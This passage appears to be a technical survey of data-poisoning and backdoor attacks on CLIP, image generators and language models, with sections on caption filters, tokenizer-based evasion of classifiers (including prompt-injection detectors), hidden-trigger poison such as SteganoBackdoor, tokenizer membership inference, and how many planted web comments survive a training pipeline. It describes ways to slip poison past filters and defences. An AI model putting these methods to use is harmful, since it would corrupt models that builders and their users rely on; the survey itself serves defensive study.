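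The researchers trained models on a million image-caption pairs. Of these, 840 (about 0.08%) were poisoned, with 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 pictures. The attack worked on 95.8% of the pictures, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method. The researchers also planted a backdoor by adding a trigger sentence to captions paired with pictures of boats. When a search included that sentence, the top result was a boat 98.7% of the time.

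Yao and colleagues report similarity scores for a few sample captions, including 87.7 for one about a refrigerator in a kitchen and 75.3 for the one about the girl. But these scores measure each caption's similarity to an average embedding for the class "refrigerator", not to the picture the attacker attaches it to. A high score means the caption fits the wrong class well, which would tend to lower its CLIP score with the actual picture.

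Yao and colleagues tested methods that change how CLIP trains or repair it afterwards, but not a CLIP-score filter. The attack still worked on 64 to 75% of the pictures. *TraceGuard* did run the filter, which removed 93.7% of the poisoned pairs but reduced the attack's success rate by only 46 percentage points. A filter can therefore catch nearly all of an attacker's pairs and still leave enough to do harm.

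### Poison with the right caption

Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds faint changes to a picture that alter the features a model computes from it. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The altered photographs still look like dogs, so the caption "dog" fits, but their features resemble those of one particular picture of a cat. An image generator trained on enough of them produces that cat when asked for a dog. Jang and colleagues found that using many different cat pictures as targets made the attack fail or badly damaged the generated images.

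Such a picture should pass the filter if its changes affect only the features the image generator uses, because CLIP still recognises a dog and the score stays high. If the changes also move CLIP's embedding towards the cat, the score with the caption "dog" should fall, and the picture could be rejected. Jang and colleagues did not run a caption filter on Nightshade's pictures.

Their own attack adds a visible logo and leaves the caption unchanged, with the aim of making an image generator put the logo into its pictures even when nobody asks for it. They first fine-tune the generator SDXL on pictures of the logo, then use it to edit the target picture lightly several times to see where a logo appears naturally, such as on a backpack. Finally, they redraw only that spot in the original picture, matching the style of its surroundings.

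The logos changed the CLIP score between image and caption by only 0.008 in both datasets, one of high-quality generated images and one of tarot cards. Logos pasted at random places changed it by 0.015 and 0.010. A typical pair that scored 0.30 would stay above a cutoff of 0.28. Jang and colleagues concluded from these scores that an attacker could easily pass a CLIP filter by choosing images that already score well, but they did not run such a filter.

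They did test whether people or the AI model GPT-4o would reject the pictures. Each participant saw 25 altered and 25 original pictures, one at a time, with a warning that some might be manipulated. Participants flagged few of the carefully inserted logos but easily spotted the pasted ones. GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures slightly more often than people did, but it wrongly rejected originals at nearly the same rate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might notice more.

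The table shows how often SDXL, after fine-tuning on the poisoned data, put the logo into pictures it generated from prompts that did not mention a logo.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | High-quality pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An attacker could hardly poison a quarter of a web-scale corpus. The attack is more realistic against the small datasets that people share for fine-tuning, and those in the experiment contained 3,000 and 78 images. With a trigger, the attack needs a far smaller share of poisoned images. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the dataset was enough to make the logo appear in 48.5% of test images.

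The logo can also spread without further work by the attacker. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on images generated by a poisoned model, and the second model also produced the logo. If people post such images online with accurate captions, the images should pass a CLIP filter.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make the caption check more effective. *TraceGuard* also tested VDC, a filter that uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between images and their captions. It removed 46.9% of the poison on average, but also 23.0% of the clean pairs. It caught only 14% of Shadowcast's poison.

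The attacks above do not interfere with the filter itself. An attacker could instead use image scaling to make the filter score a different picture from the one the model receives, or poison the data that a builder uses to train a new CLIP filter.

### Whose pictures the filter removes

*Who's in and who's out?* applied DataComp's rule to 12.8 million pairs and examined which pairs the rule kept. Pairs with English captions passed most often, at 48%. English captions made up 35.5% of the total and the filter kept 30% of all pairs, so only about 20% of pairs in other languages passed. This is to be expected, because CLIP learned mainly from English captions.

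The filter also favoured stock-photo sites, online shops and some large American and British news sites. Websites with non-Western country domains generally did worse. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other words for identity.

The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate gender and age in pictures with a single face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Pictures of women over 20 were generally less likely to pass the filter than pictures of men over 20, while the reverse was true for children and teenagers.

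The filter changes the mix of people and places in the dataset, but these results don't prove that CLIP treats otherwise identical pairs differently. Some groups may appear more often on websites with better alt text. The results also don't measure people's actual identities, since the software makes mistakes and a keyword may not describe the person in the picture.

The results also suggest that attackers could improve their odds by using clean, stock-style photographs with literal English captions, which should pass more often than legitimate pictures with captions in other languages. The filter is also not a safety filter, since 25% of the 4,104 pairs from websites categorised as unsuitable for work passed, compared with 30% of all pairs.

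### Processing the pictures

A builder can try to destroy hidden changes instead of detecting them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested tools that add faint changes to artworks to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. They found that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures with standard upscaling software, greatly weakened the protection.

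The study covered protection against style imitation, not Nightshade, so it is only indirect evidence that the same processing would stop Nightshade. But in both cases timing favours the builder, who can use processing invented after a picture was published, although an attacker can design new pictures to survive it. Upscaling would do little against Silent Branding, because the logo is an ordinary visible part of the picture.

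### Giving each picture a new caption

If poison depends on a false link between a picture and its caption, the training program can break the link by choosing another caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare each picture with a pool of 10,000 captions and train on the best match. A bicycle photo with a caption about cats should then get a caption about bicycles.

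An ordinary CLIP score compares one embedding for the whole picture with one for the whole caption. Zhang and colleagues instead compare every small patch of the picture with every token of the caption. If *S<sub>uv</sub>* is the similarity between patch *u* and token *v*, matching them costs 1 − *S<sub>uv</sub>*. The program looks for the cheapest way to match all the patches with all the tokens:

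cost = min<sub>*T*</sub> Σ<sub>*u*,*v*</sub> *T<sub>uv</sub>* (1 − *S<sub>uv</sub>*)

Here *T<sub>uv</sub>* is the amount of patch *u* assigned to token *v*. The amounts cannot be negative, and the total for each patch and each token is fixed, so the program can't match only the two most similar parts and ignore the rest. This is an optimal transport problem, and Zhang and colleagues add a term that makes it faster to solve.

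The new method reduced the attack success rate to 0% in 13 of 15 cases, which covered five attacks on each of three datasets. On a dataset of a million pairs, targeted poisoning succeeded 93.75% of the time with normal training, 56.25% with RoCLIP and 0% with the new method. RoCLIP is an earlier defence that also replaces captions but compares only whole-picture embeddings. The model's average accuracy on ten standard image tests without extra training rose from 10.4% to 13.1%. The main drawback is the additional computation.

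These experiments tested known attacks with mismatched captions, not attacks designed to evade the new method. An attacker might add captions to the pool that match the target picture patch by patch. A logo would probably survive because the picture would still contain it whichever accurate caption the program chose.

Earlier results for RoCLIP also varied widely with the test conditions. Yao and colleagues found that ToxicTextCLIP's attack on single pictures succeeded 70.8% of the time against RoCLIP. *TraceGuard*, which used a smaller dataset of 100,000 pairs, reports that RoCLIP reduced the attack's success by 92.9 points but also lowered normal performance by 17.8 points.

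### Looking for patterns across the corpus

TraceGuard searches for groups of pairs that could teach a model the same false lesson. One of its tests finds the ten pictures most similar to a given picture and checks whether their captions resemble its caption. If *N*(*i*) is the set of those ten pictures and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of caption *i*, scaled to length 1, this support is

support(*i*) = (1/10) Σ<sub>*j* ∈ *N*(*i*)</sub> *e<sub>i</sub>* · *e<sub>j</sub>*

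A bicycle photo with a caption about cats gets low support, because similar photos have captions about bicycles. Other tests check for phrases that recur across the corpus, or for a phrase whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks all image-caption pairs in several ways and looks for those that repeatedly come near the top. It then decides how many to remove without being given the amount of poison.

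TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison across the 19 attacks, along with 5.4% of the clean pairs. For 13 of the attacks, the success rate after training was at most 1%. TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP. It removed 91.3% of that attack's poison, but the success rate was 94.0% afterwards, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

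The researchers also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. Against BadCLIP++, a newer version of BadCLIP, changing both the pictures and the wording reduced detection to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. Adapting the Text-Guided Backdoor worked better. With two alternative phrasings, TraceGuard caught only 12.7% of its poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

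TraceGuard can also fail when little of the data is poisoned. In the BadCLIP++ tests, it missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and attacks on web datasets can need far less poison than that. TraceGuard's speed tests covered datasets of up to about 600,000 pairs, a tiny fraction of a web-scale corpus.

Silent Branding was not among the 19 attacks, but Jang and colleagues suggest a similar defence against it: examining pictures in groups. When they showed GPT-4o several altered pictures together, it often detected the repeated logo, and after finding the logo in one picture it consistently found it in later ones. They considered this too expensive for large datasets. It might also be hard to apply to a web corpus, where a random group of pictures would rarely contain the same planted logo twice and genuine logos are common.

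## What can go wrong when text is cut into tokens?

A document that passes every filter then goes through the tokenizer, which cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Many of the classifiers that filter documents have their own tokenizers, which may cut the same word differently from the model's tokenizer. Tokenizers also learn their vocabulary from data, and the vocabulary can reveal something about that data.

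### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Nearly all current language models use byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. Suppose a tiny corpus contains "gear" five times, "rear" four times, "gears" three times and "seat" twice.

| Round | Commonest pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + a | 14 | ea |
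| 2 | ea + r | 12 | ear |
| 3 | g + ear | 8 | gear |
| 4 | r + ear | 4 | rear |
| 5 | gear + s | 3 | gears |

The joins, in this order, form the merge list. The tokenizer cuts up new text by applying these merges in order, so "gears" becomes one token and "seat" becomes three ("s", "ea" and "t"). Real tokenizers usually start from bytes instead of letters, do not merge across word boundaries, and often continue until they have 100,000 tokens or more.

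One extra source can change the vocabulary. If another website used the word "seat" five times, the word's count would rise to seven. After five rounds, "seat" would be a token, while "rear" and "gears" would not.

Developers often train a tokenizer on different data from the model that uses it. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Data Mixture Inference* that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train the first LLaMA tokenizer, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. For Llama 3, Meta copied the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 more, and the original OLMo used a tokenizer that another group had trained on the Pile.

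### When the filter and the model read different tokens

With the five merges above, "gears" is one token, but the misspelling "gaers" contains none of the learned pairs, so it is split into five single-letter tokens. A person can still understand it, and a large language model probably can too, but a small classifier trained to respond to the token "gears" may not.

*TokenBreak* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this through small spelling changes, such as an extra letter. The researchers tested it on nine classifiers that detect spam, toxic text or prompt injection (hidden instructions to a chatbot). The attack worked against classifiers that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, a related method, but never against those that used a Unigram tokenizer. Unigram compares the possible ways of splitting a whole word and picks the most probable one, so an altered word is more likely to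 keep its familiar core as one piece. The paper also proposes a partly effective defence that does not require retraining the classifier.

An attacker can also change the characters in a text without visibly changing the spelling. Boucher and colleagues replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and inserted invisible characters or control codes. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which reuses their method to hide evidence from automated fact-checkers, explains that a classifier's tokenizer turns the altered words into the wrong pieces or into a single "unknown" token. A search program tries many changes and keeps those that lower the classifier's score for the correct answer, so the attacker must be able to query the classifier repeatedly but doesn't need to see inside it. Anyone can do this with a publicly released filter.

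Neither attack was tested on a filter for pretraining data. Attacking pretraining is harder because a poisoned document has to teach the model something, while a chatbot only has to understand the altered text once. If the document misspells a company's name, the model learns about the misspelling and may not connect it with the real name. *Fact-Saboteurs* found that the search often altered the words that mattered most to a claim, such as names and main verbs. The trick therefore suits an attacker who needs to disguise a few words that would trigger a filter and can leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the filter is a plain word list, altering one letter in each of those words is enough.

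Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of the same character into one form, and a stronger version called NFKC also turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. But NFKC does not delete zero-width spaces, and it leaves a Cyrillic "а" in an English word unchanged because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a". A builder also needs a table of lookalikes, applied only to words that mix alphabets, and a list of invisible characters to remove, though these steps do not correct deliberate misspellings. Cleaning has to happen before filtering, and the model should train on the cleaned text, so that the filter and the model receive the same characters.

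### Poison made for one tokenizer

The effect of a poisoned text can also depend on how the model's tokenizer cuts it. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) built poisoned examples that make a classifier misjudge any text containing a chosen name, although the examples never mention that name. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* had already shown this was possible, but its examples read less naturally and had a weaker effect.

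Xue and colleagues begin with a negative film review that contains the name, such as "James Bond", and carries the false label "positive". A program then replaces one token at a time. It prefers replacements that meet three conditions:

- training on the example still pushes a test model towards calling reviews with the name positive;
- the text remains about as predictable as ordinary reviews;
- none of its tokens resembles those of the name.

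The finished examples no longer contain the name, and their effect depends on the exact combination and order of ordinary-looking words. The researchers added 50 such examples to a set of more than 67,000 film reviews, so they made up less than 0.1% of the total. A RoBERTa model trained on this set classified 93.5% of negative reviews containing "James Bond" as positive. A series of defences, including one that looks for words that make a text less predictable, removed only 13 of the 50 examples, and the attack still succeeded 88.1% of the time.

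The same examples hardly affected models with other tokenizers:

| Poison made for | Model trained on it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa-base | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | BERT-base | 5.5% |
| BERT | BERT-base | 92.4% |
| BERT | RoBERTa-base | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 97.2% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 11.2% |

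Xue and colleagues conclude that the poison works only on models that use the tokenizer it was made for. The attacker does not need the target model, since a smaller model with the same tokenizer will do. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of other differences between the models. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in their original training data and in the numbers they have learned for each token, and the two Qwen models come from the same developer. A cleaner test would train the same model twice on the same data with different tokenizers.

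If the tokenizer is the cause, a builder could make such poison ineffective by splitting the text differently from how the attacker expected. Xue and colleagues suggest defences of this kind but did not test any. Changing the tokenizer is practical only before pretraining, because a finished model has learned what its existing tokens mean. A builder starting from scratch could train a new tokenizer and keep it private until training ends. Reusing a public tokenizer, as Olmo 3's builders did, lets attackers know in advance how the text will be split.

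Retokenizing would not stop most of the poison described in earlier sections. A false statement about bicycle pedals remains false however the tokenizer cuts it, and a backdoor with a visible trigger in every poisoned document doesn't depend on a sequence of tokens that retokenizing would break. SteganoBackdoor attacks fine-tuning on labelled examples, so its numbers don't show how many documents an attacker would need in a pretraining corpus.

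A tokenizer mismatch can also hurt defenders. Many methods for detecting poison involve training a substitute model and checking it for signs of a backdoor. If the substitute's tokenizer differs from the real model's, the poison may have no effect on the substitute, in which case the test will miss it.

### Glitch tokens

When a tokenizer and a model are trained on different data, some tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary may hardly ever occur in the model's training data, so the model learns almost nothing about them. Researchers call these glitch tokens because a prompt that contains one can make the model behave strangely.

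The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. Debenedetti and colleagues think that it and other usernames became tokens because the tokenizer's training data repeated them so often. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents an automatic way to find under-trained tokens like this one. A model adjusts each token's embedding during training. If a token rarely occurs, its embedding gets few adjustments and tends to stay small, so an unusually small embedding suggests that the token is under-trained. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) cites Land and Bartolo's finding that these tokens can stop a model from following instructions.

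Sawada and Goyal found a milder form of the problem in the language model Qwen2. They cut German sentences into unusual tokens and asked the model to translate them. For some sentences, a small change in the tokens made the translation much worse, and these sentences tended to contain tokens with smaller embeddings. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if under-trained tokens were partly the cause.

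These works describe glitch tokens as accidents, and none reports an attacker creating one on purpose. In principle, an attacker could try by repeating an invented word on many pages, so that it enters the tokenizer's vocabulary, and relying on deduplication to remove those pages from the model's training corpus. The model would then have a token that it never learned to handle, and anyone could put that word in a prompt. This would work only if the builder trained a new tokenizer on data from before deduplication. The builder could also easily prevent it by counting how often each token occurs in the final corpus and dropping the unused ones before training the model.

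### What the merge list reveals

Many companies publish their tokenizers, even when they keep the training data secret, so that customers can calculate what a request will cost. Hayase and colleagues showed that the merge list reveals the proportions of languages, code and other kinds of text in the tokenizer's training data.

Each merge was the commonest pair at that moment, which limits what the data can have looked like. Here is an example with invented counts per thousand pairs. The tokenizer merged these three pairs in the order shown:

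| Pair | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| e + r | 40 | 4 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |
| o + n | 30 | 2 |

Let *c* be the share of code in the data. Because "er" came before the semicolon pair,

40(1 − *c*) + 4*c* ≥ 20*c*, so *c* ≤ 0.71

Because the semicolon pair came before "on",

20*c* ≥ 30(1 − *c*) + 2*c*, so *c* ≥ 0.63

Two comparisons have already narrowed the share of code to between 63% and 71%, and a real merge list gives a huge number of them. Since the attacker has to estimate the counts from similar text, some of the resulting inequalities will contradict each other, so the attacker looks for the proportions that violate them least.

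Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for ten languages and about 1.4 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. The typical error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers estimated the counts from Wikipedia but had trained the tokenizers on general web pages.

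The method estimated that 62.6% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. Outsiders cannot check these figures exactly, but the figures fit what OpenAI has said about the models. The leak seems more useful to auditors than to attackers. An attacker could use it to learn which languages are scarce in the data, but it does not identify individual documents.

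### Extracting a secret vocabulary

A company that does not publish its tokenizer can still leak the vocabulary through the model. Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether a string was a single token by using the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can read at once. They stated a fact, repeated the string many times and then asked about the fact. They chose the number of repeats to fill three-quarters of the window if the string was one token. If it was two tokens, the repeats took up one and a half windows and pushed the fact out, so the model could no longer answer.

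One attack recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary with about 820 million queries by starting from single bytes and testing ever longer combinations. Working out how the tokenizer cuts a particular text takes far fewer queries, roughly 30,000 per megabyte. Each query has to fill most of the context window, so the attack costs much more on current models, which have far larger windows than GPT-2. However, someone who wanted to use SteganoBackdoor would not need the whole vocabulary, because a few queries could show whether a secret tokenizer matches a public one.

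### Was a website in the data?

The vocabulary can also show whether the tokenizer's data included a particular website. In the tiny corpus above, "seat" became a token only when the additional website was present. An attacker learns more from rare words, because common words get their own token whether or not one site is included.

Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested whether a tokenizer can reveal which websites it was trained on, using about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 sites. They trained each target tokenizer on a random half of the sites and then tried to identify those sites. In their best attack, they trained 96 more tokenizers, some with a given site and some without, and checked whether the target contained the unusual tokens that appeared only when the site was included.

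Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, replaced this comparison with a simpler measurement. They cut the site's text with the target tokenizer and calculated what share of the tokens appeared in few of the comparison tokenizers. They then compared this share with the share for tokenizers trained without the site. The attack needed only 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers.

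| Vocabulary size | Measure | Tong and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | AUC | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| 80,000 | Sites found at 1% false alarms | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 200,000 | AUC | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| 200,000 | Sites found at 1% false alarms | 34.6% | 36.8% |

The new attack ranks sites better overall, but it finds fewer than the other attack when the vocabulary is small and false alarms must be rare. Both attacks improve with a larger vocabulary, which has room for more rare strings. Large sites are also easier to detect, and Tong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200 pages.

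These results probably overstate the risk for commercial tokenizers. Each target tokenizer was trained on fewer than a million pages, so a site with several hundred pages could easily push a rare word over the threshold. In a sample a thousand times larger, the same site would seldom determine whether a word crossed it. Both teams also assumed that the attacker can obtain similar data and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer. Still, even tokenizers trained on large samples contain some traces of individuals. Tong and colleagues point to the token "davidjl" in OpenAI's tokenizers, which is part of a Reddit user's name.

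Deleting rare tokens reduces the leak with little downside. When Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training data, the average length of a token in English text fell by only 0.5%. But Jain and colleagues still reached an AUC of 0.768 against a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens with this defence. To lower the AUC to about 0.59, they had to raise the minimum to 256 occurrences, which removed roughly 115,000 tokens.

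### Keeping the merge list private

A model does not need the merge list after training. Sawada and Goyal gave Qwen2's 7-billion-parameter model text cut using only the vocabulary. One method goes through each word from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 0.656 to 0.705. Translation quality fell slightly for German (from 0.502 to 0.495 on a standard scale) and more for Czech (from 0.685 to 0.633). The study covered only one model, so other models might lose more.

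A company could therefore publish only the vocabulary, and customers could still count tokens if the company also cut text this way. It would have to renumber the tokens first, because their numbers usually follow the order of the merges. Hayase and colleagues' method would then lack the information it depends on. Jain and colleagues' attack would work as before, because it uses only which tokens exist and how often a site's text contains them. In their tests, the attack still reached an AUC of about 0.71 on tokenizers trained with a randomised merge order.

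An insider could also sabotage the merge list. When Sawada and Goyal shuffled it, Qwen2 still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly, but a score for how closely its longer texts resembled human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.245. A developer who tested the altered tokenizer only on multiple-choice questions could miss most of the damage.

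## What share of planted text survives a whole pipeline?

Most of the experiments so far test one or two steps, but an attacker's text has to get through every step. Graf and colleagues' HalfLife analysis combines the steps to estimate how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training corpus.

Three things have to happen. The page must accept text from outsiders, the extractor must keep the comment, and the filters must keep the page with the comment in it. The probability of inclusion is therefore a product:

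P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep it)

The second and third probabilities count only cases that met the earlier conditions.

To estimate them, the researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's crawl of December 2025. Posting on live websites could have harmed the sites or their readers, so they simulated the comments, extracted the text with Resiliparse, and applied the public filters of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The three rates were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%:

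0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the published rates multiply to 0.13%. The 5.5% is itself the product of three filtering rates. The table shows what happens to 100,000 randomly chosen pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts outside text | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Filtering, first rate | 28.8% | 704 |
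| Filtering, second rate | 40.4% | 284 |
| Filtering, third rate | 47.1% | 134 |

The largest loss comes before any filter runs, because most pages have nowhere for a stranger to write.

### How far to trust the three rates

The first rate depends on what counts as accepting text. In a larger count of 100 archive files from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues detected comment systems on 372,883 pages, but only 84,429 of those had a form that didn't require an account. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 such files, so 100 files would hold about 2.16 million. Pages with open forms are therefore about 3.9% of those counted, close to the 3.4% in the formula, while pages with any comment system are about 17%. An attacker willing to register accounts could reach several times as many pages.

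However, a form in a page's HTML doesn't show whether the site would publish a comment, since the server may block automated posts and a moderator may delete them. The researchers acknowledge that their count may therefore be too high.

Dolma 3's filters judge whole documents, so a short, ordinary comment usually passes if the page around it does. Survival therefore depends more on the page than on the comment, so the figures in *Olmo 3* allow a rough check of HalfLife's 5.5%. Heuristic and language filters kept 15.4% of the web documents, and the final training mix used 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion left after deduplication, or 33%. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.0%, which is not far from HalfLife's figure.

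But this leaves out deduplication, which removed 75% of the documents that had passed the first filters. Including it lowers the rate to 1.2%. Olmo 3 drew on 104 crawls, and a sample from one crawl can't show how many of its pages also appear in the others.

The lower figure understates how much planted text survives. If twenty crawls captured the same blog post, deduplication removes nineteen captures but leaves the post in the corpus. Among near-duplicates, Olmo 3 keeps the most recent capture, which is most likely to contain a new comment. Filtering rates of 1.2% and 5.0% would make the whole product 0.03% and 0.12% respectively, so HalfLife's 0.13% is probably near the upper end for this pipeline.

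The formula also has no term for the crawler's next visit. HalfLife starts from pages that Common Crawl has already captured, but a comment posted today enters the archive only if the crawler comes back. Only 783 million of the 2.16 billion addresses in the December crawl were new, so the crawler does often return to known pages, but an attacker can't predict from this how soon it will return to a particular one.

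Finally, these rates describe one public archive and one public pipeline, not those of commercial laboratories.

### From a share of pages to a number of comments

An attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the corpus, which spammers could do easily. This estimate uses only the second and third rates, which together come to 4.0%, because the attacker can skip pages that don't accept comments. Most pages don't, so an attacker who drew pages at random would succeed on only 0.13% of them and would need about 190,000.

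Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with Wikipedia, the usual example of a source that attackers could edit. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3's pool, or 0.067%, about half of HalfLife's 0.13%. But the 0.067% is a share of the finished pool, while the 0.13% is a share of the pages that enter the pipeline, most of which are removed.

A fairer comparison counts only the pages that survive the pipeline. Suppose a builder made a corpus from the December crawl alone, and somebody had commented on all 73 million pages that accept comments. If 5.5% of all pages survived, the corpus would have about 119 million documents, and 2.9 million of them, or 2.4%, would contain a planted comment. By this measure, comments could reach far more documents than Wikipedia does, but no attacker would comment on that many pages, and each comment would be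 a small part of its document.

### Does the 250-document result apply here?

The number 250 comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues conclude from their own estimate that comments can exceed known poisoning thresholds. The arithmetic is right, but it combines two different kinds of text.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it random gibberish, and never had to pass a filter. The average web document in Dolma 3's pool has only about 840 tokens. If a document like theirs were posted as a blog comment, it would make up most of the text on many pages, so the filters would mainly be judging the comment rather than the blogger's prose. Moderators would also be likely to notice it, and a builder who had a language model rewrite the pages would destroy nearly all the gibberish.

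HalfLife's survival rates therefore don't apply to these documents, and the 250-document threshold doesn't apply to ordinary comments. A short false claim has a better chance of surviving the pipeline, but nobody has shown that 250 short false claims are enough to change a model's answers.

Olmo 3's mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest training set that Souly and colleagues tested. Assuming that 250 documents would still be enough is therefore an extrapolation.

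### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues ran training experiments with text that could pass as a comment. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 20 short exchanges in which somebody asks which is better and gets an answer that favours the first. The design follows the one Zhang and colleagues used to change a model's opinions, and the highest dose was the same, 0.1% of the training data.

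They trained models of five sizes from scratch and measured how often each preferred the favoured name. Models trained on clean data did so 51 to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate in the base model and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
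|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the base models shifted by about 19 to 21 points regardless of size. At the lowest dose, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, so larger base models were more sensitive to rare poison.

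Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift was 2.6 points at the highest dose of poison and 2.3 at the lowest, although the highest dose was a hundred times the lowest. Because the dose made so little difference, the remaining shift may be partly noise.

The exchanges in the table used the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily look for. The researchers repeated the test at the highest dose with the labels "Q" and "A", and again with no labels. In the largest model, the shift with "Q" and "A" fell from 19.3 points before tuning to 2.2 afterwards. The version without labels, which looks most like a real comment, fell from 18.2 points to −0.3, which is no measurable effect. The test of the base models also favoured the attacker, because its questions had the same format as the poison.

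One of the example exchanges has roughly 60 tokens. The imaginary corpus from the December crawl would have about 100 billion tokens, and only 4.0% of posted comments would reach it. A dose of 0.1% would therefore take some 42 million comments, which is more than half the number of pages that accept comments. A dose of 0.001% would take about 420,000, which is within reach of a large spam operation but well above the 6,300 calculated from the 250-document figure.

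Changed opinions did persist through post-training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so the fading that Graf and colleagues observed may depend on the tuning recipe. It certainly depends on the kind of poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that they then trained on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to run a command the attacker chose. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens and consisted of varied, ordinary-looking documents that stated this false rule in prose.

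This backdoor was more effective in larger models. When the trigger was text that can occur naturally in the names of a victim's folders, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

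A possible explanation for the difference is that instruction tuning includes many balanced answers to ordinary questions, which counteract a preference for Citroën, but nothing that contradicts a rule about an unusual situation. Neither study tested this. Hu and colleagues also assume that the poison is already in the corpus, so their success rates, like those of Souly and colleagues, must be combined with a survival rate that nobody has measured for their documents.

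### Generated pages in the archive and in FineWeb

HalfLife is a simulation. The best evidence on text that people have put online comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which traced the output of anti-AI tools from public websites into Common Crawl and then into a finished corpus.

The researchers started from 173 candidate addresses on Reddit and kept eight that people had described as serving generated content. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from these eight between January and June 2026, all from three addresses run by the tools' own developers.

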